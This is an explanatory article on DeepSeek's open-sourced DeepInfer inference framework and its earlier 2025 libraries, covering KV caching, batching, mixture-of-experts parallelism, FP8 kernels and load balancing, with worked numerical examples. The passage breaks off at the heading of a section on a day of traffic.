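# DeepInfer and DeepSeek's earlier open-source infrastructure releases

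## What an inference framework does, and what DeepSeek has released

DeepInfer is the software that DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, uses to run its language models for the public. DeepSeek published it on 20 October 2026. One cluster of DeepSeek's machines handles 155 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.8 billion a second, according to company figures reported that day in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026). A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. DeepSeek can charge little for this service largely because its software is efficient. The release makes that software available to competitors who want to undercut DeepSeek's prices.

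DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 with V3 and R1, two models that anyone may use and modify for free. Shen's *AI start-up DeepSeek to open-source 5 code repositories next week* describes that openness as critical to the company's rise. But publishing a model is a much smaller step than publishing the software that serves it. Companies that sell access to open models have usually kept that software to themselves, which helped support their income, according to *重磅！DeepSeek宣布开源原生推理框架* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 21世纪经济报道. Its reporter knew of no other leading model company that had opened the framework it actually runs.

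Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. An inference framework, or engine, is the software that schedules those requests and runs the model on many chips at once. According to DeepSeek's announcement, which appeared in English in Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), the framework's efficiency directly affects the computing cost and power consumption of an AI service.

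### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant sends the model the question, the conversation so far and the contents of several files, perhaps 98,000 tokens in all. That is close to the average input of 98,400 tokens on the Huawei machines that serve part of DeepSeek's traffic, according to DeepSeek figures in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, a Science and Technology Daily report by 崔 (2026).

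The service first converts the request into tokens, and a scheduler assigns it to a group of chips. In the next stage, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, layer by layer, and produces the first token of the answer. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. Attention, the operation that relates a token to the ones before it, uses the keys and values of all those earlier tokens, so the system stores them in the KV cache.

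The model generates the remaining tokens of the answer one at a time, in a stage called decode. For each new token, it computes one new key and value per layer, combines them with the stored ones, and adds them to the cache. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole conversation again for every token. DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that caching makes the work per token grow only in proportion to the length of the text.

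The cache is also useful after the answer is finished. The programmer's next message will repeat nearly everything in the last one, and a service that has kept the keys and values can skip that part of prefill. On the Huawei machines, 97.2% of input tokens were already in the cache. That leaves about 2,800 of the 98,400 tokens in an average request to process, which largely explains the median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token. After that, users received 137.9 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about four seconds in total.

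The cache takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to a comparison by Zhao and colleagues. The programmer's conversation would take up 6.9 gigabytes on DeepSeek-V3 and 51 on Llama, and a large GPU has roughly 100 gigabytes to share among all its users. DeepSeek has continued to reduce the memory needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its paper on the model that DeepInfer now serves, reports that the part of the cache that must stay in the chip's fast memory is 890 bytes per token, so the same conversation would take up less than 90 megabytes there.

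### Why serving many users together is cheap

A GPU's speed can be limited by how fast it does arithmetic or by how fast it moves data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. In prefill, the GPU loads a layer's weights (the model's learned parameters) once and applies them to thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. In decode, it loads the same weights to produce a single token for each user, and the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time while data loads from memory.

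*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a small 7-billion-parameter model whose weights take up 14 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100 chip can read about 2,039 gigabytes a second from its memory, so reading all the weights takes about 7 milliseconds. The chip must do this for each token, which limits a single user to at most about 145 tokens a second. Computing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 14 billion operations. The chip can do 312 trillion operations a second, so it could produce some 22,000 tokens a second if memory speed were not a limit. Serving one user at a time leaves more than 99% of the chip's computing capacity unused.

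The remedy is batching, in which the chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for many users. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $3.80 with one user. With 32 users on the same model and chip, they cost 12 cents if each step still takes 7 milliseconds. A company that keeps its batches full can charge a small fraction of what a company with half-empty batches must charge, which is the main reason serving software affects price so much.

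Requests in a batch finish at different times, so if the batch had to run until its longest answer was done, most of its places would soon be empty. Modern engines avoid this with continuous batching. Each short iteration advances every active request by one token, as *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) describes, and between iterations waiting requests take the places of finished ones.

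Larger batches help only up to a point, because users share the weights but each has a separate KV cache, which the chip must also read at every step. In a case study in *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), decoding for 64 users on Nvidia's H20 chip used 80% of the memory bandwidth but only 12% of the arithmetic capacity. The usual split, with prefill limited by arithmetic and decode by memory, has exceptions. According to *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised prefill and decode chips, memory can limit prefill when prompts are very short or very long, and arithmetic can limit decode when batches are very large, though cache sizes and waiting times seldom allow such batches.

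Larger batches make each user wait longer. Engineers measure throughput, the number of tokens a system processes in a given time, and latency, how long a user waits. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) divides latency into the time to the first token, which depends mostly on prefill, and the average time per token after that. Suppose that 256 users share the A100 from the example above and that each step now takes 20 milliseconds. Total output rises from about 4,600 tokens a second to 12,800, and the cost per million tokens falls to 4 cents, but each user's speed drops from 145 tokens a second to 50. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports the same pattern in measurements of three Qwen models. As batch size increases, throughput rises by less and less, while the delay per token keeps growing.

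Besides choosing a point on this curve, an operator can move the curve with better software. One way is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large model checks them together. On live traffic, DeepSeek's version let V4-Flash, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, generate text 60% to 85% faster for each user than DeepSeek's previous method did at the same total throughput (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *DSpark*).

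### Experts, separate machines and kernels

The 7-billion-parameter model fits on one chip. DeepSeek's models are far larger and use mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion in its main body and uses 8 billion per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. This saves a lot of arithmetic but makes good batches harder to get.

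Suppose a layer has 64 experts, each token uses 8 of them, and one chip serves 64 users. At each step, an expert receives 8 tokens on average, so the chip has to read the weights of all 64 experts but does very little computation with each. If 64 such chips pool their users and each chip holds one expert, there are 4,096 tokens per step. Each expert then receives 512 on average, and each chip reads the weights of one expert instead of 64. Spreading one model's experts over many chips in this way is called expert parallelism. When DeepSeek described its service in March 2025, it gave larger batches as the first reason for using expert parallelism, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*.

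This arrangement adds communication time, because every token has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated this delay for V3 on a common type of network, with each chip handling 32 tokens at a time. Even if computation took no time, the transfers across 61 layers would take 14.76 milliseconds per token, limiting each user to 67 tokens a second. A similar calculation for Nvidia's GB200 systems, whose internal links are 18 times as fast, gives about 1,200 tokens a second, a figure the engineers call purely theoretical. Uneven demand also causes delays. If one expert is popular, its chip finishes last and the other 63 wait, so engines need load balancing to spread the work evenly.

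Prefill and decode also interfere with each other when they run on the same chips. A newly arrived 98,000-token prompt can delay everyone whose answer is still being generated. Large services therefore run the two stages on separate groups of machines, which is called disaggregation, and configure each group for its stage. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 2 to 8 GPUs for prefill and over 64 to 128 for decode, according to 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, a technical reading of the released code. Disaggregation also needs a fast network, because the KV cache has to move from the prefill machines to the decode machines.

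Kernels are the lowest level of an inference framework. They are small programs that perform calculations on a GPU or similar chip. If one kernel adds two lists of numbers and a second multiplies the result, the first has to write the sum to memory and the second has to read it back. A single kernel that does both avoids this write and read. In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek replaced a sequence of four kernels with one, which halved the memory traffic of that step. Most of the model's layers now run with 15 kernels in prefill and 11 in decode.

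### Weights, libraries and the engine

A company can publish any of these layers without the others, and most often it publishes the weights. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, whether or not the company also publishes its data and code. People who care about the term "open source" distinguish it from open weights. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who rate models for the European Open Source AI Index, judged DeepSeek's models "at best" open weights, because the training data and crucial parts of the training process remained private. Someone who wants to run a service can generate answers with the weights, but the weights don't reduce the cost of generating them.

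A component library might hold fast kernels for attention, or the code that carries tokens between experts on different chips, and engineers can build it into whatever engine they already use. *DeepSeek-R1*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, says that the model does not count as open-source AI but that many of the tools around it are open source.

The engine coordinates the parts, deciding which requests enter the next batch, where their caches go, which kernels run and when the chips exchange data. Most outsiders who run DeepSeek's models use one of two open-source engines, vLLM or SGLang. vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, and by early 2025 its developers had used one of DeepSeek's techniques to improve efficiency by up to 16%, according to Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Open-Sources AI Model Training Details*. SGLang's developers set out to match DeepSeek's own system.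 SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment on 96 Nvidia H100 chips, tested with 2,000-token prompts, that processed 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip machine. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that both engines could run DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on Nvidia chips the day it was released in 2026.

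DeepSeek's competitors therefore had capable engines long before October 2026. DeepInfer is also only part of DeepSeek's system. The published code covers offline inference, which means running a fixed batch of prompts without a server that accepts live requests. DeepSeek has not released the storage system for KV caches or the load balancing between copies of the model. *DeepInfer* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, concludes that a team that needs to serve customers today should use vLLM or SGLang. The business daily's prediction that cloud companies could now approach or even undercut DeepSeek's own costs assumes that they can supply the missing parts themselves.

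DeepSeek began open-sourcing its infrastructure before DeepInfer, starting with the FlashMLA library on 24 February 2025 (TechNode, 2025). Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) lists the four releases that followed that week. In April 2025 the company explained why it would not publish its entire inference engine. According to 杨's *DeepSeek 宣布将内部推理框架 DeepInfer 开源* (2026), the October 2026 announcement presents DeepInfer as the next step after the models, the kernel libraries and tools for TileLang, a language for writing kernels. The same day DeepSeek released deepseek-recipe, which converts between requests and tokens in the same way as its own service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

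| Date | Release | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–28 February 2025 | FlashMLA, DeepEP, DeepGEMM, parallelism strategies, 3FS | Libraries for computing, communication and load balancing, and a file system | Xinhua |
| 1 March 2025 | "DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview" | Article describing the design and economics of the service | Pandaily |
| April 2025 | Statement on the inference engine | Reasons for not publishing the engine whole | Riley |
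| Mid-2026 | DSpark and DeepSpec | Trained models for speculative decoding, and code for training more | Cheng and colleagues |
| Before 20 October 2026 | TileLang tools and kernel libraries | Tools for writing kernels, and finished kernels for inference | 杨 |
| 20 October 2026 | DeepInfer | The engine, for offline inference with V4.1-Flash | Riley |
| 20 October 2026 | deepseek-recipe | Conversion between requests and tokens | TechNode |
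| 2 December 2026 | DeepInfer code for Huawei Ascend | The version that serves live traffic on Huawei's chips, again without the full online system | 崔 |

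## The February 2025 libraries for computing, communication and load balancing

On 21 February 2025 DeepSeek announced on X that it would publish five code repositories the following week, one a day, TechNode reported. On its Open-Source Week page, DeepSeek (2025) described the code as "humble building blocks of our online service: documented, deployed, and battle-tested in production". This was a strong claim about quality, because much of the code that accompanies AI research has only run in experiments. The drawback is that code a company writes for its own service suits that company's machines.

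DeepSeek's machines used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 sold in China with slower links to comply with US export rules. Eight H800s share a server, or node. According to Zhao and colleagues, a GPU can in practice send about 160 gigabytes a second to other GPUs in its node over NVLink, but only about 40 to GPUs in other nodes. Several of the February libraries exist largely to work around the limited bandwidth between nodes.

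DeepSeek released FlashMLA on Monday 24 February, DeepEP on Tuesday and DeepGEMM on Wednesday. On Thursday it released DualPipe, EPLB and recordings of how computing and communication overlapped on its own GPUs. It released a file system, 3FS, on Friday and a description of the whole service on Saturday.

### FlashMLA and the compressed KV cache

Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 runs attention in 128 parallel units called heads, which can pick up different relationships between tokens. If each head stored its own key and value of 128 numbers each, the KV cache would hold 32,768 numbers per token per layer. At two bytes per number, V3's 61 layers would need about 4 megabytes per token. The 98,400-token coding request described earlier would need about 390 gigabytes, more than several GPUs can hold.

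Many models save memory by having groups of heads share keys and values, a method called grouped-query attention. DeepSeek uses multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead. The model learns a matrix that compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers, and the system caches only that list. Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting cache sizes, which follow directly from how many numbers each model stores:

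| Model | Method | Numbers stored per token in each layer | Layers | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Multi-head latent attention | 576 | 61 | 70.272 KB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query attention | 2,048 | 80 | 327.680 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query attention | 2,048 | 126 | 516.096 KB |

Compression would be of little use if the GPU had to expand every stored list again at each step. A rearrangement of the arithmetic avoids this. Let *c* be the stored list for an earlier token and *U* the matrix that expands it into one head's key. Attention compares the new token's query *q* with that key by computing *q* · (*Uc*), which equals (*U*ᵀ*q*) · *c*. The GPU can therefore transform the query once and compare it with all the stored lists as they are. For the values, it takes a weighted average of the compressed lists and expands only the average. (This applies to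 512 of the 576 numbers. The other 64 carry information about the token's position, and the model keeps them uncompressed.)

FlashMLA is the kernel that does this calculation during decode on Hopper, the Nvidia chip generation that includes the H800. It can process conversations of very different lengths in one batch. It divides the cache into blocks of 64 tokens, so a growing conversation doesn't need one continuous stretch of memory. DeepSeek reported that FlashMLA reached 3,000 gigabytes a second on the H800 when memory speed was the limit, and 580 TFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations a second) when arithmetic speed was the limit.

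Decode is usually limited by memory, but MLA can make arithmetic the bottleneck in attention because it shrinks the cache and uses each number it reads far more often than other methods do. For each earlier token, the GPU reads 576 numbers, or 1,152 bytes, and uses them for all 128 heads. That takes about 280,000 operations, or 242 per byte. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, where 16 heads share each key and value, gives 16 operations per byte. A chip that read V3's cache at 3,000 gigabytes a second for all 128 heads would need about 725 TFLOPS to keep up, more than the kernel could deliver. DeepSeek therefore needed a kernel that was fast at both memory access and arithmetic.

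### DeepGEMM and 8-bit multiplication

Most of the remaining work in a language model is general matrix multiplication (GEMM). A layer multiplies a table with one row of numbers per token by a table of weights. V3 does most of this with 8-bit numbers (FP8) instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory the numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed.

An 8-bit number can have at most 256 different values. In the format DeepSeek uses, the largest is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Software therefore multiplies numbers by a scaling factor to fit them into this range, and reverses the scaling afterwards. Suppose a matrix contains one value of 1,000 and many values near 0.001. If the whole matrix shares one factor, chosen so that 1,000 becomes 448, the small values become about 0.00045 and all round to zero.

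DeepSeek uses a separate scaling factor for every 128 numbers in a token's row and for every 128-by-128 block of weights, so a very large value affects only its own group. In tests on two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the relative loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%, according to Zhao and colleagues.

Adding the products causes another problem. Each number in the output is a sum of thousands of products, and the H800's fast matrix circuits keep only 13 binary digits after the point when they add, so small products can be lost as the total grows. DeepGEMM lets these circuits add a limited number of products, then moves the partial sum to the chip's ordinary circuits, which apply the scaling and add with 32-bit precision. This takes extra time, and much of the engineering in DeepGEMM consists of doing it while the matrix circuits process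 the next group.

With mixture of experts, there is a further complication: every expert has its own weights and receives a different number of tokens. Launching one kernel per expert would be slow, so DeepGEMM handles a group of experts at once. It has two layouts for this:

- In training and prefill, it places the tokens for all the experts one after another in a single table, with each expert's part padded to a suitable length.
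- In decode, engineers record the whole sequence of kernels in advance to save time, before anyone knows how many tokens each expert will receive. DeepGEMM then reserves a fixed number of rows per expert, and a mask marks the rows in use so that the kernel can skip the rest.

The headline speed was "up to 1350+" TFLOPS, but the documentation of DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* (2025) shows that speed depends heavily on batch size. Multiplication by one matrix from V3 ran at 1,058 TFLOPS with 4,096 tokens and at only 206 with 64, because with so few tokens the chip spends most of its time reading weights. Processing 64 times as many tokens therefore took only about 12 times as long. The improvement over DeepSeek's own earlier code, which was already carefully optimised, was larger for small batches. DeepGEMM was 1.4 to 2.7 times as fast with 64 tokens, but at most 1.2 times as fast with 4,096. For a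 company that serves users, the gains at small batch sizes probably mattered more than the peak speed.

The core of DeepGEMM is a single function of about 300 lines. It can be short partly because the library compiles each kernel at runtime, when the exact matrix sizes are known. This also allows unusual block sizes, which can leave less of the GPU idle. The H800 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Dividing a 256-by-7,168 output into 128-by-128 blocks gives 112 blocks, leaving 20 SMs idle. Using 128-by-112 blocks instead gives 128 blocks and leaves only 4 SMs idle.

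DeepSeek's engineers also sped up their kernels by editing the compiled program. They had noticed that a newer version of Nvidia's compiler made a similar kernel faster, compared the machine code, and found that one bit had changed in a series of instructions. They guessed that the bit lets a group of threads give way to others, and wrote a script to make a similar change in their own code. In some cases this made their kernels more than 10% faster. DeepSeek also acknowledged that the library performed poorly on some matrix sizes, and asked outsiders for improvements.

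### DeepEP and the exchange of tokens

With expert parallelism, any GPU may have tokens for experts on any other GPU, so the GPUs exchange data in a pattern called all-to-all. DeepEP provides the kernels for dispatch, which sends tokens to their experts, and combine, which returns the results.

A token in V3 is a list of 7,168 numbers at this point and goes to eight experts, besides one shared expert that every token uses. DeepSeek sends the numbers in 8-bit form to halve the traffic but returns the results in 16-bit form, because accuracy suffers otherwise. A GPU with 128 tokens sends about 7.3 megabytes and receives 14.7. A network card that carries 50 gigabytes a second needs at least 147 microseconds for the first transfer and 294 for the second. The documentation of DeepSeek's *DeepEP* lists measured times of 192 and 369 microseconds for a group of 128 GPUs. V3 has 58 layers with experts,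 so the exchanges add up to about 33 milliseconds per generated token. Without some way to hide this time, no user could get more than about 30 tokens a second.

In prefill and training, a GPU may have 4,096 tokens to send at once, and the total amount of data crossing the slow network between nodes matters most. DeepSeek designed V3 itself to reduce that amount. The model's 256 experts form eight groups of 32, with one group per node, and each token may use experts in at most four nodes. If several of a token's experts are in the same node, DeepEP sends the token there once over the network and passes on copies over NVLink. A token with eight experts then crosses the network at most four times instead of eight.

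This forwarding takes up some of the GPU's SMs, which can't do calculations in the meantime. In training, DeepSeek used up to 20 of the 132 SMs for communication. The receiving side's CPU also has to wait for the number of incoming tokens before continuing. These delays are small in a transfer of thousands of tokens.

Decode steps are short and each contains 58 exchanges, so DeepEP has a separate set of low-latency kernels for decode that send each token directly to its destination. They use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes straight into the memory of another machine. They also reserve enough memory for the largest possible delivery, which avoids waiting for a count of incoming tokens. This uses more memory, so DeepSeek recommended fewer than 256 tokens per GPU.

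The low-latency kernels can also run in the background. DeepSeek splits a batch into two halves. While the network cards move the tokens of one half, the GPU computes attention or experts for the other, and the program waits until it needs the tokens to check that they have arrived. The transfer uses no SMs. This overlap can hide most of the 33 milliseconds, as long as there is enough computation to fill the time.

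AiNews reported that in February 2025 the kernels for large batches reached 153 to 158 gigabytes a second within a node and 43 to 46 between nodes, close to what the hardware allows. It also reported that a single low-latency dispatch or combine took 163 to 369 microseconds. Outsiders soon improved on these figures. In April 2025 engineers at Tencent made the large-batch kernels up to 30% faster. In June a change to use NVLink wherever possible sped up the low-latency kernels, cutting the time for dispatch among eight GPUs from 163 microseconds to 77.

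DeepEP was the library most closely tied to DeepSeek's own machines. DeepSeek had fully tested it only on InfiniBand, a type of fast network, and had set the defaults for its own cluster. For extra speed, the code read memory in a way that Nvidia's documentation leaves undefined. This method gave correct results in DeepSeek's tests on Hopper chips, and users could turn it off on other chips.

### DualPipe and communication in training

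DualPipe applies the same idea to training. During training, the model processes text in a forward pass, then runs a backward pass through the layers in reverse to work out how each weight should change. *Introducing Piper* (2026), from the University of Washington's SyFI Lab, explains that V3 spent about as long routing tokens between nodes as doing the calculations. If routing and calculation ran one after the other, the GPUs would be idle about half the time.

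In a layer where attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine each take one unit of time, two batches processed one after the other take eight units, and the GPU computes in only four of them. If the second batch starts one unit after the first, the GPU computes the second batch's attention while the first is in dispatch, then runs the experts on the first batch while the second is in dispatch. Both batches finish after five units. With a steady supply of batches, the GPU computes almost all the time. DualPipe overlaps the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another in this way.

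DualPipe also reduces a second kind of idle time. Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into stages on different GPUs, and the last stage is idle at the start until the first batch has passed through all the others. DualPipe sends batches in from both ends at once. DeepSeek's *DualPipe* documentation (2025) compares the idle time, or "bubble", with that of two earlier schedules. Let *p* be the number of stages, *F* the time for a forward pass through one stage, *B* the time for a backward pass, *W* the time for the part of the backward pass that deals with the weights, and *O* the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap.

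| Schedule | Idle time | With *p* = 16, *F* = 2, *B* = 3, *W* = 1, *O* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B*) | 75 |
| ZB1P | (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B* − 2*W*) | 45 |
| DualPipe | (*p*/2 − 1)(*O* + *B* − 3*W*) | 21 |

The last column is an illustration that assumes each pass includes one unit of communication, which DualPipe hides. Most of DualPipe's benefit depends on hiding that communication. If the overlapping passes took as long as separate ones (*O* = 5), the idle time would be 35, not much less than with ZB1P.

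DualPipe needs more memory because each GPU holds one stage from each end of the model, which doubles the parameters it has to store. Sea AI Lab's *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* points out that the two halves of the schedule mirror each other, so engineers can cut it in half and avoid the duplication. DualPipe was also less ready to use than the other libraries, because users have to write the most difficult part, the overlapping step, for their own model. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is one of its three named developers.

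### EPLB and the busy expert

Even when communication is hidden, a popular expert can keep one GPU busy while the others wait, and the popular experts change with what users ask. EPLB (expert parallelism load balancer) copies busy experts and spreads them across GPUs. SGLang has adopted the method, according to NVIDIA's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) in SGLang*.

Suppose four GPUs hold eight experts, A to H. In each step, expert A receives 400 tokens, B receives 200 and the other six receive 100 each. Each GPU has room for one more expert, so EPLB can add four copies. Each time, it duplicates the expert with the most tokens per copy. It duplicates A first, which leaves 200 tokens for each copy of A, the same as B. It then adds two more copies of A and one of B, after which every copy has 100 tokens. Finally, EPLB distributes the copies so that the token totals are as even as possible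 across the GPUs.

| GPU | Before | Tokens | After | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | 500 | A, B, C | 300 |
| 2 | B, D | 300 | A, B, D | 300 |
| 3 | E, F | 200 | A, E, F | 300 |
| 4 | G, H | 200 | A, G, H | 300 |

Before the change, the other GPUs wait for GPU 1 to process 500 tokens, and GPUs 3 and 4 are idle for more than half of that time. Afterwards, the experts' computation takes 40% less time if it depends only on the number of tokens. The copies increase the memory needed for experts by 50% in this example, and in decode a GPU also has to read their weights, so the real gain there is smaller. For V3, DeepSeek planned proportionally fewer copies, 32 for 256 experts in prefill, and planned to reselect which experts to copy about every ten minutes.

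EPLB also tries to keep each group of experts within one node to limit traffic over the slow network, since V3 sends each token to only a few groups. The tool is a single Python file of about 160 lines. Zhang (2025), in *Code Review*, worked through it in about an hour and noted that no paper explains the method. The file calculates where the copies should go from an estimate of how busy each expert will be. An operator must supply that estimate and the code that moves the weights while the service is running.

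The weak point is the load estimate, which is based on the past ten minutes, so a placement can be right on average but wrong for the batch that has just arrived. *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reports that GPUs could still have uneven workloads with both DeepEP and EPLB in use. It introduces two corrections that act on the current batch. Waterfill sends work for the shared expert to less busy GPUs. LPLB divides tokens among the copies of an expert by solving a small optimisation problem that minimises the busiest GPU's load.

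### What outsiders could build

| Library | Use | Speed on the H800 in February 2025 | What users had to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Inference (decode) | 3,000 GB/s; 580 TFLOPS | A model with MLA, and management of the cache |
| DeepGEMM | Training and inference | Up to 1,350 TFLOPS | Conversion of numbers to 8 bits |
| DeepEP | Training and inference | 153–158 GB/s within a node, 43–46 between nodes | Settings for their own network |
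| DualPipe | Training | None given | The overlapping step for their model |
| EPLB | Inference | None given | Estimates of demand, and code to move experts |

Engineers who already had an inference engine benefited most, because they could replace its slowest parts without redesigning the rest. They could also use the code in commercial products, since DeepSeek published DeepGEMM, DualPipe and nearly all of DeepEP under the MIT licence. vLLM now has a wrapper for DeepGEMM so that its developers don't have to rewrite their code when the library changes. SGLang's developers built their 96-GPU deployment of DeepSeek's models around DeepEP. Companies that trained their own mixture-of-experts models could also use DeepGEMM and DeepEP. Someone who ran a model without experts or MLA would have found little of use apart from DeepGEMM's basic kernels.

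The February code couldn't serve users without a separate inference engine. It had no server to accept requests, no scheduler to form batches, and no software to move KV caches from prefill machines to decode machines or to divide traffic between copies of a model. The libraries made individual operations fast, but how well the GPUs are used over a whole day depends mostly on these missing parts, so the published speeds are a poor guide to what it would cost an outsider to run a service.

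### Later chips and models

The 2025 speeds are now mainly of historical interest. In April 2025 DeepSeek released a version of FlashMLA that reached 660 TFLOPS on the same H800. Later that year Nvidia contributed kernels for its next generation of chips, Blackwell. In September DeepSeek added support for V3.2, a model with sparse attention, which uses only a selection of earlier tokens. The decode kernels for this model can read a cache in which most numbers use 8 bits. According to DeepSeek's *FlashMLA*, this cache needs 656 bytes per token in each layer, compared with 1,152 before.

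On Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, the sparse prefill kernel reached 1,450 TFLOPS, more than twice the 640 it reached on the H800. The decode kernel was slower on the B200, at 350 TFLOPS compared with 410 on the H800, and DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not really optimised this kernel yet.

DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM*, which at first ran only on Hopper chips, also gained support for Blackwell. DeepEP changed more than the others. Machine Heart's *DeepSeek Unveils Tile Kernels and DeepEP V2* covered a complete rewrite released in April 2026, shortly before the V4 models. The new version replaces the separate interfaces for large batches and low latency with a single one and supports groups of up to 2,048 GPUs. In training a model like V3, it needs 4 to 6 SMs for communication, down from 24, and is at least as fast, according to the new documentation of DeepSeek's *DeepEP*. But it uses more memory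 and no longer has the low-latency mode that used no SMs.

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026). For V4, it combined the exchange of tokens and the experts' calculations in one kernel. The paper *DeepSeek V4* describes this kernel as fully overlapping computation, communication and memory access. SGLang's first-day support for V4 used FlashMLA, DeepEP and the combined kernel, which is part of DeepGEMM, according to LMSYS (2026).

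Other companies have adapted the libraries to chips that DeepSeek's code didn't support. FlashMLA has versions for GPUs from AMD and several Chinese makers, including MetaX, Moore Threads and Hygon. vLLM Ascend's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB)* describes how the same method of copying busy experts works on Huawei's processors. EPLB was easy to adapt because it only calculates where experts should go. FlashMLA and DeepEP depend on details of Nvidia's hardware, so engineers have to rewrite much of the code for each new chip type.

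## The March 2025 account of the V3 and R1 service

Outsiders could use the February libraries to speed up individual operations, but they didn't know how DeepSeek combined them into a service. On 1 March 2025 the company published an explanation, without more code, of how it ran V3 and R1, which share one architecture, on H800 GPUs. It included figures for a day of traffic. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the English text.

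### Prefill units and decode units

DeepSeek runs the model on two kinds of server group. A prefill unit has 4 nodes (32 GPUs), and a decode unit has 18 nodes (144 GPUs). Each unit holds V3's 256 experts plus 32 extra copies of busy ones, 288 in total, so each prefill GPU holds nine and each decode GPU holds two. Every GPU also has its own copy of the shared expert and the attention weights, and computes attention for its own requests.

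Decode needs more GPUs than prefill because each request normally contributes only one token per step. If each GPU serves 128 requests, each expert averages 32 tokens per step in a single node and 512 in a decode unit. In prefill, a single prompt can supply thousands of tokens at once, so 32 GPUs are enough.

The layout only makes sense for a company with many users. Anyone who copies it exactly needs at least one unit of each kind, for a total of 176 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, these cost about $8,400 a day even if nobody sends a request.

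### Two half-batches

Prefill and decode both use the overlapping half-batches that DeepEP makes possible. In prefill, the two halves alternate. According to DeepSeek's *profile data*, the company may split a single prompt between the halves so that attention takes equally long in both. In decode, the stages take unequal time, so simple alternation would leave gaps. DeepSeek therefore divides attention into two steps and uses a five-stage pipeline.

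Splitting a batch also slows computation, because GPUs multiply small matrices less efficiently. SGLang Team found that the overlap in its own version raised prefill throughput by 27% to 35%. In decode, it raised throughput by 25.5% with 256 tokens per GPU but lowered it by 27% with 32. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports smaller decode gains, between 5.8% and 9.4%, for a similar system on Huawei's chips. Those chips have very fast links, which probably leave less waiting time to hide.

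### Three load balancers

DeepSeek uses three load balancers to keep an overloaded GPU from holding up the rest of its unit.

The prefill load balancer assigns prompts to GPUs, aiming to equalise both the number of tokens and the amount of attention computation on each. Equal token counts don't guarantee equal work, because each token attends to all the tokens before it. A prompt of 8,000 tokens requires about 32 million comparisons per attention head, while eight prompts of 1,000 tokens require about 4 million in total. A GPU with the long prompt would send the same number of tokens to the experts as a GPU with the eight short ones, but it would have eight times as much attention to compute.

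The decode load balancer distributes answers in progress to equalise the number of requests and the total KV cache size across GPUs. The number of requests determines how many tokens each GPU sends to the experts, and the cache size determines how much data it reads for attention. A GPU with 100 conversations of 10,000 tokens each reads ten times as much data as one with 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens each.

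The expert-parallel load balancer distributes the experts themselves, as EPLB from the February releases does. The SGLang team found that EPLB made prefill 1.49 times as fast and decode 2.54 times as fast, a much larger gain than the half-batches gave. But the team had given EPLB usage statistics that matched the test data, and real traffic is less predictable.

DeepSeek explained what the two request balancers should equalise, but not how they assign requests to GPUs. It didn't publish code for either.

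### One day of traffic

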